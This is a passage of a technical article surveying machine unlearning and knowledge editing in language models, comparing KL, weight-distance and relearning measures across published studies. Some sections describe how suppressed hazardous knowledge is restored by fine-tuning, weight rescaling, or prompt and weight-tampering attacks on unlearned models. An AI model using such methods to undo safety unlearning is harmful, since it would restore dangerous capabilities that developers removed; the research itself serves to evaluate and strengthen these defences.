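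On ZsRE, accuracy scores improved as the model changed more. Token accuracy rose from 38.5% before editing to 43.4% at the default penalty, although the model's top token stayed the same for fewer than half the questions. Perhaps editing 2,000 short answers into the model taught it to answer in the dataset's style.

The paper describes the accuracy scores as only weakly correlated with the penalty. That is fair for exact match on MCF, which had a rank correlation of 0.20 with the average disturbance of other keys. Comparison accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.87, so it ranked the settings in nearly the right order, but its values fell within a very narrow range. The range was wider on another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where comparison accuracy fell from 85.5% to 68.5%. KL did not follow the penalty perfectly either. On ZsRE with Qwen, it was slightly lower at the weakest penalty (4.76)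 than at the second weakest (5.02).

The penalty is also an imperfect standard for judging the scores. It limits how much activations in the edited layers change, and Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that its strength does not fully determine locality. They don't report how many edits succeeded at each setting, so the sweep doesn't show whether fewer edits succeeded under stronger penalties.

KL can be high even when an edit changes only the model's wording, not its knowledge. Suppose the original model starts its answer with "Massachusetts" 90% of the time and "MIT" 10% of the time, and an edit reverses these figures. The KL is 1.76, four times the MEMIT average, but the model still gives the same employer. Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring only at the last token of the question ignores other valid continuations and any errors later in the answer.

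### Ten editors compared

Liu, Xu and colleagues used these measures to compare ten editors on Llama 3 8B Instruct, again writing 2,000 facts at once. Eight are MEMIT or methods in the same family. The other two are WISE, which stores edits in additional memory, and RLEdit, which trains a separate network to produce them. "Success" is the share of edited facts that the model adopted. Before editing, it was 7.6% on MCF and 38.1% on ZsRE.

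| Editor | MCF success | MCF comparison accuracy | MCF KL | MCF same top token | ZsRE success | ZsRE KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE | 18.0% | 83.4% | 0.09 | 97.7% | 40.6% | 1.75 |
| RECT | 96.8% | 87.9% | 0.42 | 76.9% | 91.8% | 0.58 |
| MEMIT | 97.4% | 87.7% | 0.43 | 76.8% | 92.3% | 0.59 |
| NAMET | 97.4% | 87.7% | 0.43 | 76.8% | 92.5% | 0.61 |
| PRUNE | 97.5% | 87.8% | 0.43 | 76.8% | 92.5% | 0.59 |
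| EMMET | 99.8% | 87.3% | 0.54 | 74.4% | 97.0% | 0.69 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6% | 87.2% | 0.63 | 71.2% | 90.8% | 0.92 |
| AdaEdit | 99.0% | 84.1% | 1.09 | 62.4% | 92.7% | 2.19 |
| PMET | 99.2% | 83.9% | 1.15 | 61.2% | 93.2% | 2.29 |
| RLEdit | 57.8% | 49.2% | 5.62 | 2.6% | 71.0% | 3.51 |

A low KL is a good result only if the edits also succeed. WISE has by far the lowest KL on MCF, but only 18% of its edits succeeded. The unedited model would have a KL of zero and a success rate of 7.6%. On ZsRE, WISE's KL on unrelated outputs was about three times MEMIT's, yet the model it edited gave hardly any more of the new answers than the unedited model did.

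The editors that succeeded on most facts differ more clearly in KL than in comparison accuracy. MEMIT and AlphaEdit are half a point apart in accuracy, but AlphaEdit's KL is 0.63 and MEMIT's is 0.43. AlphaEdit is designed to leave protected keys unaffected, and Liu, Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that it does so only approximately. This comparison tests one large batch of edits, though, and AlphaEdit's main advantage in other experiments was that it kept working for longer when edits were made one at a time.

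Methods with a higher KL sometimes generalize better to paraphrases. PMET's KL on MCF was more than twice that of MEMIT, but 92.3% of its edits also worked on paraphrases, compared with 80.3% for MEMIT. EMMET reached 89.7% on paraphrases with a KL of only 0.54, so it seems preferable to PMET unless the 2.6-point difference matters.

On Llama, RECT, MEMIT, NAMET and PRUNE score almost the same on every measure. This may be because RECT and PRUNE mainly limit updates that have become too large, which matters more over a long sequence of edits than in a single batch.

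Liu, Xu and colleagues also checked whether each measure ranks the editors similarly on both datasets. They used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of editors ranked in the same order on both datasets minus the share ranked in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. They left RLEdit out of the two smaller tests, on GPT2-XL and Qwen.

| Measure | Llama 3 8B | GPT2-XL | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
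| Exact match | 0.28 | 0.10 | −0.43 |
| Comparison accuracy on MCF, token accuracy on ZsRE | −0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Retain KL | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Same top token | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

The methods rank in a fairly similar order on both datasets when measured by KL, but there is almost no agreement between the datasets when they are ranked by accuracy. Part of this difference arises because the third row compares two different scores, as ZsRE has no false answers to use for comparison accuracy. However, exact match is the same score on both datasets, and its rankings also agree poorly. On Llama, the main disagreement in the KL rankings is WISE, which drops from first place on MCF to seventh on ZsRE.

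### KL on a new task as a predictor of forgetting

A retain set can never include everything a language model knows. Shenfeld and colleagues claim that it may not have to, because the KL divergence on a new task predicts how much the model will forget about its old tasks. Their experiments, and the ones that follow, are about fine-tuning in general and don't involve unlearning or model editing.

One study trained dozens of models with different settings to compare supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on answers from an outside source, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers. Among models that performed equally well on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less.

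To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on 500 images of digits and 500 images of clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. The network only had to distinguish even digits from odd ones, so any even label counted as correct for an image of a 4, and many different sets of outputs could be equally accurate. They then tested which measure of change best predicted forgetting, meaning the loss of accuracy on clothing. The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve explains.

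| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(original‖changed) | 0.96 |
| KL(changed‖original) | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| L2 distance between weights, weighted by Fisher matrix | 0.58 |
| L1 distance between weights | 0.34 |
| L2 distance between activations | 0.55 |
| L1 distance between activations | 0.52 |

The order of the two models in the KL divergence made little difference here, but comparing outputs by KL predicted damage on old tasks much better than comparing weights. Even weighting the weight changes by the Fisher matrix gave an R² of only 0.58, although Shenfeld and colleagues calculated that matrix on old-task inputs, where it should estimate the damage most directly. The weight changes were probably too large for the Fisher approximation to hold.

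In language models, the relationship was weaker, with an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, and measured forgetting with six unrelated benchmarks. They suggest that noise in the estimates explains the weaker fit.

A correlation alone wouldn't show that staying close in KL prevents forgetting, so they also changed the KL on purpose. For each digit image, they calculated which perfectly accurate distribution of labels was closest to the original model's outputs, then used supervised fine-tuning on labels drawn from it. For example, if the original model gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.2, it can keep that spread and be accurate on every even digit. Always answering 0 would be just as accurate but would give a KL(changed‖original) of ln 5, or 1.61. The network forgot even less with this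 training than with reinforcement learning.

The appendix defines the closest distribution using KL(original‖changed). Taken literally, this is infinite for every perfectly accurate distribution, because the original model gives wrong labels at least some probability. KL(changed‖original) is finite, and the distribution that minimizes it is the original with the wrong labels removed and the other probabilities scaled up in proportion. Sampling from the original model and keeping only the correct answers gives the same distribution, which helps explain why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model.

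Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the model with the smallest KL(changed‖original) among those that are always correct. It thus solves a minimal modification problem without an added distance penalty. They acknowledge that real neural networks do not generally meet these conditions. They also acknowledge that they cannot explain why a larger KL on the new task should harm performance on old tasks.

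*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but found a weaker link between forgetting and KL. They trained small Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. Each model learned from a larger model's answers, from correct answers it had produced before training, or by reinforcement learning. Across all 18 combinations of model, task and training method, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52.

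That figure understates the relationship within each task, because KL scales differ greatly between tasks. KL reached 1,255 on the arithmetic puzzles, most likely because it is summed over every token of long answers. Calculated separately for each task from the same data, the correlation is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for each of the other two, though with only six models per task.

Much of this correlation comes from the gap between reinforcement learning and the other methods. Reinforcement learning had the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every case. But between the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, the model with the higher KL forgot less in four of the six comparisons. For example, on general knowledge, Qwen lost 14.0 points on other tasks with a KL of 3.0 and 11.9 points with a KL of 9.2. KL is therefore useful for spotting large differences in forgetting, but less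 reliable for choosing between methods that both change the model's outputs a lot.

Chen and colleagues also removed the explicit KL penalty from reinforcement learning. This made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama was learning to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning on answers collected from the model at the start of each round prevented most of the forgetting. These results suggest that the choice of training data can keep a model close to the original even without a penalty.

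### KL on the forget set

In unlearning, the forget-set prompts take the place of the new task, and the model's outputs on them have to change. A forget-set KL of zero means the model has forgotten nothing. Some methods therefore reward a larger KL on the forget set, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues point out, while penalising it on the retain set.

If the aim is to match a retrained model, the best KL from the original model is somewhere between zero and the largest possible value. Suppose the original model gives a memorised answer a probability of 90%, and a model retrained without that example would give it 30%. With the changed model as the first argument, the retrained model's KL from the original is 1.03. Pushing the answer's probability down to 1% raises the KL to 2.22 but makes the model less like the retrained one.

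Gradient ascent tends to overshoot. Zhang, Lin and colleagues used it to make a model forget 5% of the authors in TOFU. The model's similarity to the retrained model on the forget set improved briefly and then fell. Meanwhile, its KL divergence from the original model on questions about the real world grew quickly, its general performance dropped to zero, and it began to write gibberish.

This happens because gradient ascent doesn't weaken once the model has forgotten. In the yes-or-no model, gradient ascent on the answer "yes" lowers the logit at each step by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of "yes". As p approaches zero, this amount approaches its maximum, so the logit keeps falling.

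NPO multiplies the same gradient by

2r^β / (1 + r^β),

where r is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability, and β is a setting that controls how quickly the push fades. The multiplier starts at 1. With β = 1, it has fallen to about 0.02 by the time the answer is 100 times less likely than it was. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent.

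The multiplier depends only on the original model, so it slows unlearning without using any information about the retrained model. In a small synthetic experiment where retraining was possible, Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the unlearned and retrained models on both the forget and the retain data. NPO achieved better combinations of the two KL values than gradient ascent.

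## Whether a small change removes knowledge durably

Retain KL and scores on the forget set both look only at a model's outputs, so a model can do well on both while its weights still contain what it was supposed to lose. There is an argument that keeping the change small makes this more likely. It has three premises:

1. A model can pass a test of its outputs by suppressing knowledge, which means keeping it in the weights but no longer using it to answer.
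2. Suppressing knowledge can take a smaller change than removing it, and a method that minimises the change will then suppress.
3. Suppressed knowledge returns after a little further training.

### A switch and a hundred facts

A toy model shows how the premises fit together. It answers 100 questions about a subject it should forget. Its output for question i is u·wᵢ, where wᵢ stores the answer and u is a switch that all the questions share. Every weight starts at 1, so every output starts at 1. The removal constraint requires every output to be 0, so either u or all the wᵢ must be set to 0.

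| | Suppression (u = 0) | Removal (all wᵢ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights changed | 1 | 100 |
| L1 distance | 1 | 100 |
| L2 distance | 1 | 10 |
| L∞ distance | 1 | 1 |
| Answers restored by one training step on one question | 100 | 1 |

The last row is for gradient descent on half the squared error, with a learning rate of 1. After suppression, training on one question moves u back to 1, which also restores the other 99 answers. After removal, the same training restores only that question's answer. If retained questions use other weights, retain KL is zero in both cases.

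A stricter removal constraint would fix the problem while still favoring small changes. If the other answers must stay at 0 after training on any one question, the smallest L2 change that meets the constraint is 10 instead of 1.

Suppression takes a small change here only because the forgotten subject has its own switch. If retained questions used the same switch, setting it to 0 would damage the answers to those questions too, and removal might be the smaller change overall. The second premise is therefore a claim about how real models store knowledge.

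### What the evidence covers

Good evidence supports the first premise. For example, after the edits based on causal tracing described earlier, simple classifiers could still recover an athlete's original sport from the model's early layers.

There is also plenty of evidence that forgotten knowledge comes back. *DurableUn* (2026) reports that brief training on unrelated public data raised accuracy on the forget set from 2.8% to 43.6% for gradient ascent, from 1.1% to 22.2% for SalUn, and from 3.7% to 11.3% for SCRUB. SCRUB pushes the model's outputs away from the original model's on the forget set while keeping them close on the retained data.

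The method that *DurableUn* proposes went from 4.0% to zero in the same test. However, the paper also lists a figure of 4.5%, apparently for the same setting, that seems to be accuracy on retained data. A model that can answer almost nothing will resist relearning, but it will not be useful.

The second premise has the least direct evidence. Finding the smallest change that meets a removal constraint is impractical in a large model, so researchers instead check whether existing methods that move the weights less are easier to reverse.

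These comparisons need a control, because fast relearning doesn't prove the knowledge was still there. A capable model can learn new material quickly, especially if the further training includes the forgotten examples. The best control is to give the same further training to a model retrained without the forgotten examples.

### Forgotten images that came back

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) used this control with image classifiers small enough to retrain. Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights. In the main experiment, the forget set was 500 pictures of aeroplanes, a tenth of that class. They chose unusual pictures because a retrained model would recognise typical ones anyway.

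The retrained model recognised just under half of the unusual pictures. Several unlearning methods brought accuracy down to about the same level, so they appeared to have worked. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the models further on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forget set rose to nearly 100% for SCRUB, random relabelling and Circuit Breakers (which changes a model's internal activations on the forget set), but barely changed for the retrained model.

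This is the cleanest evidence for suppression, because the further training contained no information about the forgotten pictures. A simple membership inference attack did not reveal the problem. It was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 52.2% for the retrained model, compared with 50% for guessing.

Siddiqui and colleagues compared how well 12 unlearning methods resisted reversal with how far each had moved the weights, measured by L2 distance. The methods that were easiest to reverse had moved the weights only a little, and those that had moved them further were generally harder to reverse. They also checked whether accuracy drops along the straight line between the original weights and the unlearned ones. It did for the retrained model and for some of the more resistant methods, but not for SCRUB. They found that distance predicted resistance more reliably than this drop in accuracy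 did.

They then designed methods that move the weights further from the original model. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight, then trains on the retain set to repair the damage. Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights. The table gives results on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs.

| Method | Forget accuracy after unlearning | Forget accuracy after further training | Test accuracy after further training |
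|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 67.5% | 63.5% | 86.4% |
| SCRUB | 85.7% | 93.4% | 86.5% |
| Weight Distortion | 74.0% | 78.9% | 84.7% |
| Weight Dist Reg | 84.4% | 73.9% | 84.3% |

Both new methods ended closer to the retrained model than SCRUB did, but neither matched it, and both lost about two points of test accuracy. Siddiqui and colleagues found the same trade-off on CIFAR-10, where the methods that best resisted relearning had the lowest test accuracy.

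The link with distance has exceptions. Weight Dist Reg became easy to reverse on ResNet-34, a network about twice the size, perhaps because the researchers reused the settings they had chosen for the smaller one. Another of their methods aims to create a drop in accuracy between the original and unlearned weights. It moved the weights relatively little and resisted reversal poorly on CIFAR-10, but resisted it well on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes.

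The experiments also don't separate the effect of distance from the effect of the method that produces it. Noise large enough to move a model far from its original weights is likely to destroy stored details, and retraining on the retain set rebuilds only what that data supports. Rescaling a network's units can move the weights just as far without removing any knowledge.

### The same test on language models

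In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested whether distance predicts relearning in language models. They made two small Llama models unlearn TOFU authors, then measured how much the models relearned.

Their main score is extraction strength. If a model needs the first four words of a ten-word answer before it can complete the rest exactly, the score is 0.6. Recovery is the rise in this score after relearning, averaged over three kinds of further training. Utility combines nine measures of performance on other material. The table gives averages over the three TOFU forget sets for LLaMA-3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights. GradDiff is gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, and FRP is the pruning method that Chen and colleagues propose.

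| Method | L2 distance | Utility | Extraction strength after unlearning | After relearning | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 3.0 | 0.60 | 0.064 | 0.072 | 0.008 |
| GradDiff | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.123 | 0.320 | 0.198 |
| NPO | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.126 | 0.248 | 0.122 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.105 | 0.525 | 0.420 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.086 | 0.279 | 0.193 |
| FRP, stronger retain penalty | 81.4 | 0.49 | 0.099 | 0.157 | 0.058 |
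| FRP, weaker retain penalty | 111.5 | 0.38 | 0.055 | 0.085 | 0.029 |
| Selective pruning | 120.6 | 0.49 | 0.124 | 0.203 | 0.079 |

The pruning methods moved the weights about a hundred times as far as the other methods, and less of the removed knowledge returned, as Siddiqui and colleagues would predict. But distance explains little else in the table. NPO and RMU moved the weights almost equally far, but more than three times as much knowledge returned after RMU. Selective pruning moved the weights furthest of all, but more knowledge returned after it than after either version of FRP.

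The retrained model is the clearest counterexample. Its weights are only 3.0 from the original's, presumably because both models began from the same pretrained model, and it recovers almost nothing. Weights that lack the knowledge can therefore be quite close to the original ones, but they are difficult to find without retraining.

A large distance doesn't guarantee forgetting either. Chen and colleagues added random noise to Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model, which moved it about as far as FRP had. Its accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell from 58.3% to 56.2%, so it had forgotten very little. After relearning, accuracy had dropped another 2.7 points for the model with noise and 1.2 points for the FRP model. Judged only by distance and recovery, the noise would have seemed at least as durable as FRP.

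### Scoring where the change falls

Chen and colleagues argue that durability depends on which weights move. Their forget–retain alignment gap (FRAG) compares an update with two maps of the original model. For a weight W whose input has a typical activation of x_f on forget data and x_r on retained data, the maps are

F = |W| · x_f/x_r and R = |W| · x_r/x_f.

(The published version adds a tiny constant to each denominator.) F is large for weights that matter more to the forget set, and R for weights that matter more to the retain set. If D is the list of squared changes to the weights, then

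FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D),

where the cosine is 1 if two lists are proportional and 0 if they have no overlap.

Suppose a layer has two weights, both equal to 1. The first weight's input averages 2 on forget data and 1 on retained data, and the second weight's input averages 1 on forget data and 2 on retained data. Then F = (2, 0.5) and R = (0.5, 2). Deleting the first weight gives a FRAG of 0.97 − 0.24 = 0.73. Deleting the second gives −0.73, and changing both by the same amount gives 0.

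The reasoning behind the score is that training changes a weight in proportion to its input. If a weight's input is inactive on retained data, further training on that data can't change the weight, so an edit to it should last. This argument weakens when the further training includes forgotten examples, because those activate the input again.

The cosine doesn't depend on the size of the change. Reducing the first weight by 0.001 would also score 0.73, although the model would have forgotten almost nothing. So FRAG can help predict whether forgetting will last, but it can't show that any forgetting took place.

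Chen and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between each score and recovery. They excluded models whose utility had collapsed, which left 30 models, or 24 without FRP. A more negative correlation means that higher scores went more consistently with less recovery.

| Models | L2, all | L2, without FRP | FRAG, all | FRAG, without FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with 1 billion weights | −0.56 | −0.36 | −0.92 | −0.85 |
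| Llama with 3 billion weights | −0.17 | +0.13 | −0.72 | −0.71 |
| Both | −0.36 | −0.10 | −0.78 | −0.74 |

Removing FRP is a sensible check because FRAG might otherwise look good just because it favours a method built on the same idea. However, the sample is small, with 24 models from only four unlearning methods.

The L2 correlations match the distances and recoveries that the paper lists for each model, but the FRAG correlations don't match its listed FRAG scores. Without FRP, those scores give a correlation of about −0.3 for both model sizes together, not the reported −0.74, and rounding is too small to explain the gap. FRAG would still do better than L2, but by much less.

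The listed scores also show that FRAG is a coarse measure. Multiplied by 100, they range from 0.2 to 1.6 for selective pruning, but only from −0.002 to 0.016 for GradDiff, NPO and RMU. FRAG easily separates pruning from methods that change every weight slightly, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is much worse at ranking those methods against one another, which is where a prediction would be most useful.

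### How well FRP lasts, and what it costs

FRP sets to zero the weights that matter most to the forget set relative to the retain set, favoring large ones. By default it deletes 3% of the weights in the feed-forward blocks. Selective pruning is a fairer comparison than RMU, since it and FRP both make large changes. At an L2 distance of about 120, recovery was 0.049 for FRP and 0.144 for selective pruning. But FRP also had lower utility (0.37 against 0.50), so general damage may explain some of the difference in recovery.

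Chen and colleagues also compared FRP with RMU at similar levels of utility, and recovery was 1.9 to 4.9 times smaller with FRP. This is better evidence that the choice of weights matters. Similarly, in the LACUNA experiments, restricting updates to the weights known to store a fact made the forgetting harder to reverse than most other methods did.

On Qwen2.5-14B, FRP reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, and relearning did not raise it. RMU reduced accuracy to 47.9%, but relearning raised it back to 55.2%. However, FRP also lowered the model's MMLU score from 78.8% to 66.8%, while RMU lowered it by less than a point.

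Even FRP mostly delays relearning. After the longest further training on forgotten and retained examples together, extraction strength reached 0.999 for RMU, 0.820 for NPO and 0.752 for FRP. The retrained model, which started without the knowledge, reached 0.365 after training on the same data.

### Starting again from random weights

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) takes large weight changes to their extreme by replacing the whole network. It first suppresses the unwanted knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method, then trains a new, randomly initialised network to imitate the suppressed model's outputs, a process called distillation. The unwanted knowledge was much harder to restore in the new network than in the suppressed model.

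In the toy model, the suppressed version outputs 0 for all 100 questions. A new network trained on those outputs gets no training signal to store the answers, so turning its switch back on would reveal nothing. Its weights are completely different from the suppressed model's, but if it imitates that model well, its outputs are nearly the same. The change would therefore be small by retain KL but enormous by L2 distance.

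Distillation works only as well as the suppression before it, because the new network can learn any answer that the suppressed model's outputs still reveal. Distillation also requires training a network from scratch, which takes much of the computation that unlearning is supposed to avoid.

The paper therefore also tests UNDO, a version that needs less compute, which damages the suppressed model's weights with noise and repairs them by distillation. It measures robustness by how much UNDO closes the gap between plain unlearning and a model trained without the unwanted data. For example, if performance on the forgotten task after relearning is 60% with plain unlearning, 20% for the model trained without the data and 30% with UNDO, then UNDO has closed three-quarters of the gap. Robustness increased with the amount of compute used. UNDO resembles Weight Distortion, except that it repairs the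 model by training it to match a suppressed model's outputs instead of training it on the retain set.

### Measuring the speed of relearning

One could also measure durability directly by how long relearning takes. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026) adds up, over the whole course of relearning, how far a model's error on the forget set is above its final level. A higher total means slower recovery.

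This total depends on both a model's initial excess error and how fast that error falls. Suppose one model starts with an excess error of 1 that halves at each step, and another starts at 0.5 and loses a quarter of its remaining excess error at each step. Both totals are 2, but the first model has the lower error from the third measurement onwards.

Tran and Woo prove that, for a convex loss, the total is at most the initial excess loss multiplied by a measure of how much the loss's curvature varies between directions. They designed their unlearning method around this limit. It raises the forget loss by gradient ascent, and it shrinks the weights and adds noise to make relearning harder. But this is only an upper limit, so raising it doesn't guarantee a longer delay.

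Relearning speed also depends on how a network's weights are scaled. In the suppressed toy model, u is 0, so making every wᵢ ten times as large leaves all the outputs at 0. The first training step on a question would then raise its output 100 times as much as before. Dividing every original wᵢ by ten would instead make that first increase 100 times smaller, although the model would still contain the answers.

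### Why removing information isn't a guarantee

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, use this kind of rescaling to challenge the more ambitious idea that, if suppression fails because information remains in the model, proving that none remains might guarantee slow relearning. They measure information by mutual information, which is zero when knowing one variable doesn't help predict another.

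A model can relearn answers quickly even when its outputs contain no information about them. The suppressed toy model outputs only 0s, yet one training step brings every answer back. Rosati and colleagues construct a more general case, in which the final layer ignores its inputs and always produces the same values. Nobody could recover the answers from those values, but the features entering the layer are intact, and in a special case the model recovers in one step. Their construction also covers a model that never saw the harmful data but has general features that make the task easy to learn.

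Information can also remain when the behaviour has almost vanished. Suppose a model has only one weight. Training on one harmful example moves the weight to +0.5 or −0.5, depending on the example's label, and each later training step halves it. After ten of these later steps, the weight is about ±0.0005 and barely affects the output, but the label can still be read from its sign.

They tested the effect of rescaling on two existing models with 6.9 billion weights each. Developers had filtered hazardous biology out of one model's training data but not the other's. The table shows accuracy after the same amount of further training on hazardous biology questions. Rescaling does not change either model's outputs before that training starts.

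| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance after accounting for rescaling. The results on training questions fit this conclusion, but a model can memorise those questions. On held-out questions, rescaling closed about 60% of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models, and the remaining six points are hard to interpret with only three runs of each. The experiment gives stronger evidence that a measured recovery time applies only to one particular version of the weights, and that someone who has the weights can choose a version that recovers faster.

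This also makes fast relearning weaker evidence that the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed. The aeroplane experiment largely avoids this problem because the model was trained on retained pictures, which could not have taught it the forgotten ones afresh.

### When users can't reach the weights

Suppression may be enough if people can only prompt the model. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much hazardous biology knowledge they could recover from unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B. They tried five kinds of attack that use only prompts and six that alter weights or activations. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions after the most successful attack of each type. Fluency is a score out of 1 for long written answers.

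| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on weights or activations | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Circuit Breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

When attackers could use only prompts, Circuit Breakers kept the model's score slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, and the model's answers remained almost as fluent as the original's. When attackers could alter the model, they recovered nearly all the knowledge. TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, resisted these attacks best but left the model barely able to write. A company that keeps its weights private could reasonably prefer Circuit Breakers to a more durable method that does more damage to the model.

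This defence has limits even for private models. Weights can leak, and some companies let customers fine-tune models they can't download. A working prompt may also exist even if every prompt attack so far has failed. Che and colleagues found that the success of several attacks on weights or activations correlated with the success of prompt attacks on the same model, so relearning tests are informative about private models too.

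Suppression also doesn't satisfy someone who wants their data deleted, even if nobody can extract it. And a developer may undo it by accident. The model's forgotten knowledge of aeroplanes returned after training on ordinary retained pictures, so a developer who relies on suppression would need to repeat the tests after every model update.

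## Comparing methods that minimise different things

Anyone choosing between these methods has to weigh L2 distances against KL values and exam scores, and some newer methods minimise other quantities. *GRU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) minimises the change to each gradient step during unlearning. *Distributional Unlearning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo, 2025) looks for the smallest number of training examples to delete before retraining.

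| Method | What it keeps small | What it leaves free | Main measures reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest repair by verification | L1 or L∞ weight change | Outputs on inputs outside the list | Weight distance, accuracy |
| SalUn | Share of weights it may change | How far those weights move | Accuracy, membership inference |
| GradDiff | Loss on retained data | Weights and activations | Forget quality, general performance |
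| NPO with a KL penalty | Retain KL | Weights and activations | KL on forget and retain data, general performance |
| RMU | Activation change at one layer on retained text | Weights, other layers | WMDP and MMLU accuracy |
| LEACE | Average squared activation change | Outputs of later layers | Accuracy on other tasks, prediction loss |
| ROME and MEMIT | Disturbance of one matrix's outputs | Final outputs | Edit success, paraphrases, locality |
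| FRP | Share of weights it deletes | Size of each deleted weight | L2 distance, general performance, relearning |
| GRU | Change to each unlearning gradient | Total distance from the original | Retain loss, benchmark scores |
| KL-constrained diffusion unlearning | KL from the pretrained model | Weights and activations | KL, image quality, similarity to removed images |
| Distributional unlearning | Number of deleted examples | Every weight | KL between data distributions, accuracy |

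No row includes all three of a weight distance, an activation distance and an output divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues measured all three on the same models, but they studied ordinary fine-tuning.

GRU makes retention the constraint, whereas most of the other methods limit the change and treat forgetting as the constraint or as a competing term. It starts from the step that an unlearning method proposes. Suppose the unlearning gradient is (−1, 2) and the gradient of the retain loss is (1, 0). Training moves the weights against the gradient, so this step would raise the first weight and therefore the retain loss. GRU replaces the unlearning gradient with (0, 2), the nearest one that leaves the retain loss unchanged to a first approximation. This rule does not limit how far the model moves over many steps.

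### Why raw scores mislead

Unlearning methods differ in how strongly they remove information. In one TOFU test on Llama-2-7B, gradient ascent cut the extraction strength of both the forgotten and the retained answers to 0. NPO left the forgotten answers at 0.09 and the retained ones at 0.50. Gradient ascent scores better on removal and NPO scores better on retention, so these scores alone don't show which method is better overall.

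A method also tends to look best on the quantity it optimises, as the watermark and FRAG results showed. A low KL can also result from failed edits, as it did for WISE.

### Unlearning with control

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, propose to bring every model to the same level of retention and then compare removal. Their procedure, unlearning with control, mixes the original weights θ₀ with the unlearned weights θ:

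θ_mix = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ.

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the unlearned one. The method searches for the largest α at which the resulting model keeps at least a share τ of the original model's extraction strength on retained answers. τ is 0.90 for Llama-2-7B and 0.95 for Phi-1.5, a smaller model. The retained answers come from 400 TOFU questions that were not used in the unlearning.

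They chose extraction strength after testing five candidate scores. The others were perplexity, KL from the original model, the share of tokens predicted correctly, and ROUGE, which measures overlap in wording. They applied each score to models produced by four unlearning methods, before and after four attacks:

- prompts designed to get round a refusal;
- a linear decoder trained on the model's middle layers;
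- one round of further training on the forgotten data;
- random changes to 5% of the tokens in the reference answers.

A score passed if its values before and after an attack lay close to a straight line. Extraction strength was the most reliable under both relearning and the decoder. ROUGE was the least reliable under most attacks. The decoder reversed the ordering that perplexity gave on retained data.

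The relearning test is flawed because a good measure of current behaviour can fail it. A model that has suppressed an answer and one that has lost it can score the same before relearning but should score differently afterwards. Wang, Han and colleagues say in an appendix that the first two attacks deserve more weight because they don't change the model's knowledge.

The table gives extraction strength on Llama-2-7B for a forget set of 10 authors, before and after mixing. The original model scored 0.828 on retained answers and 0.774 on the answers to be forgotten.

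| Method | Retained, before | Forgotten, before | Retained, after | Forgotten, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.778 | 0.703 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 0.199 | 0.000 | 0.721 | 0.095 |
| NPO with a KL penalty | 0.499 | 0.089 | 0.721 | 0.110 |
| RMU | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.711 | 0.403 |

Before mixing, NPO had the worst removal score of the four methods. After mixing, it was a close second, and gradient ascent fell from a tie for first to last. By the time the gradient ascent model had recovered the retained answers, it had also recovered nearly all the forgotten ones.

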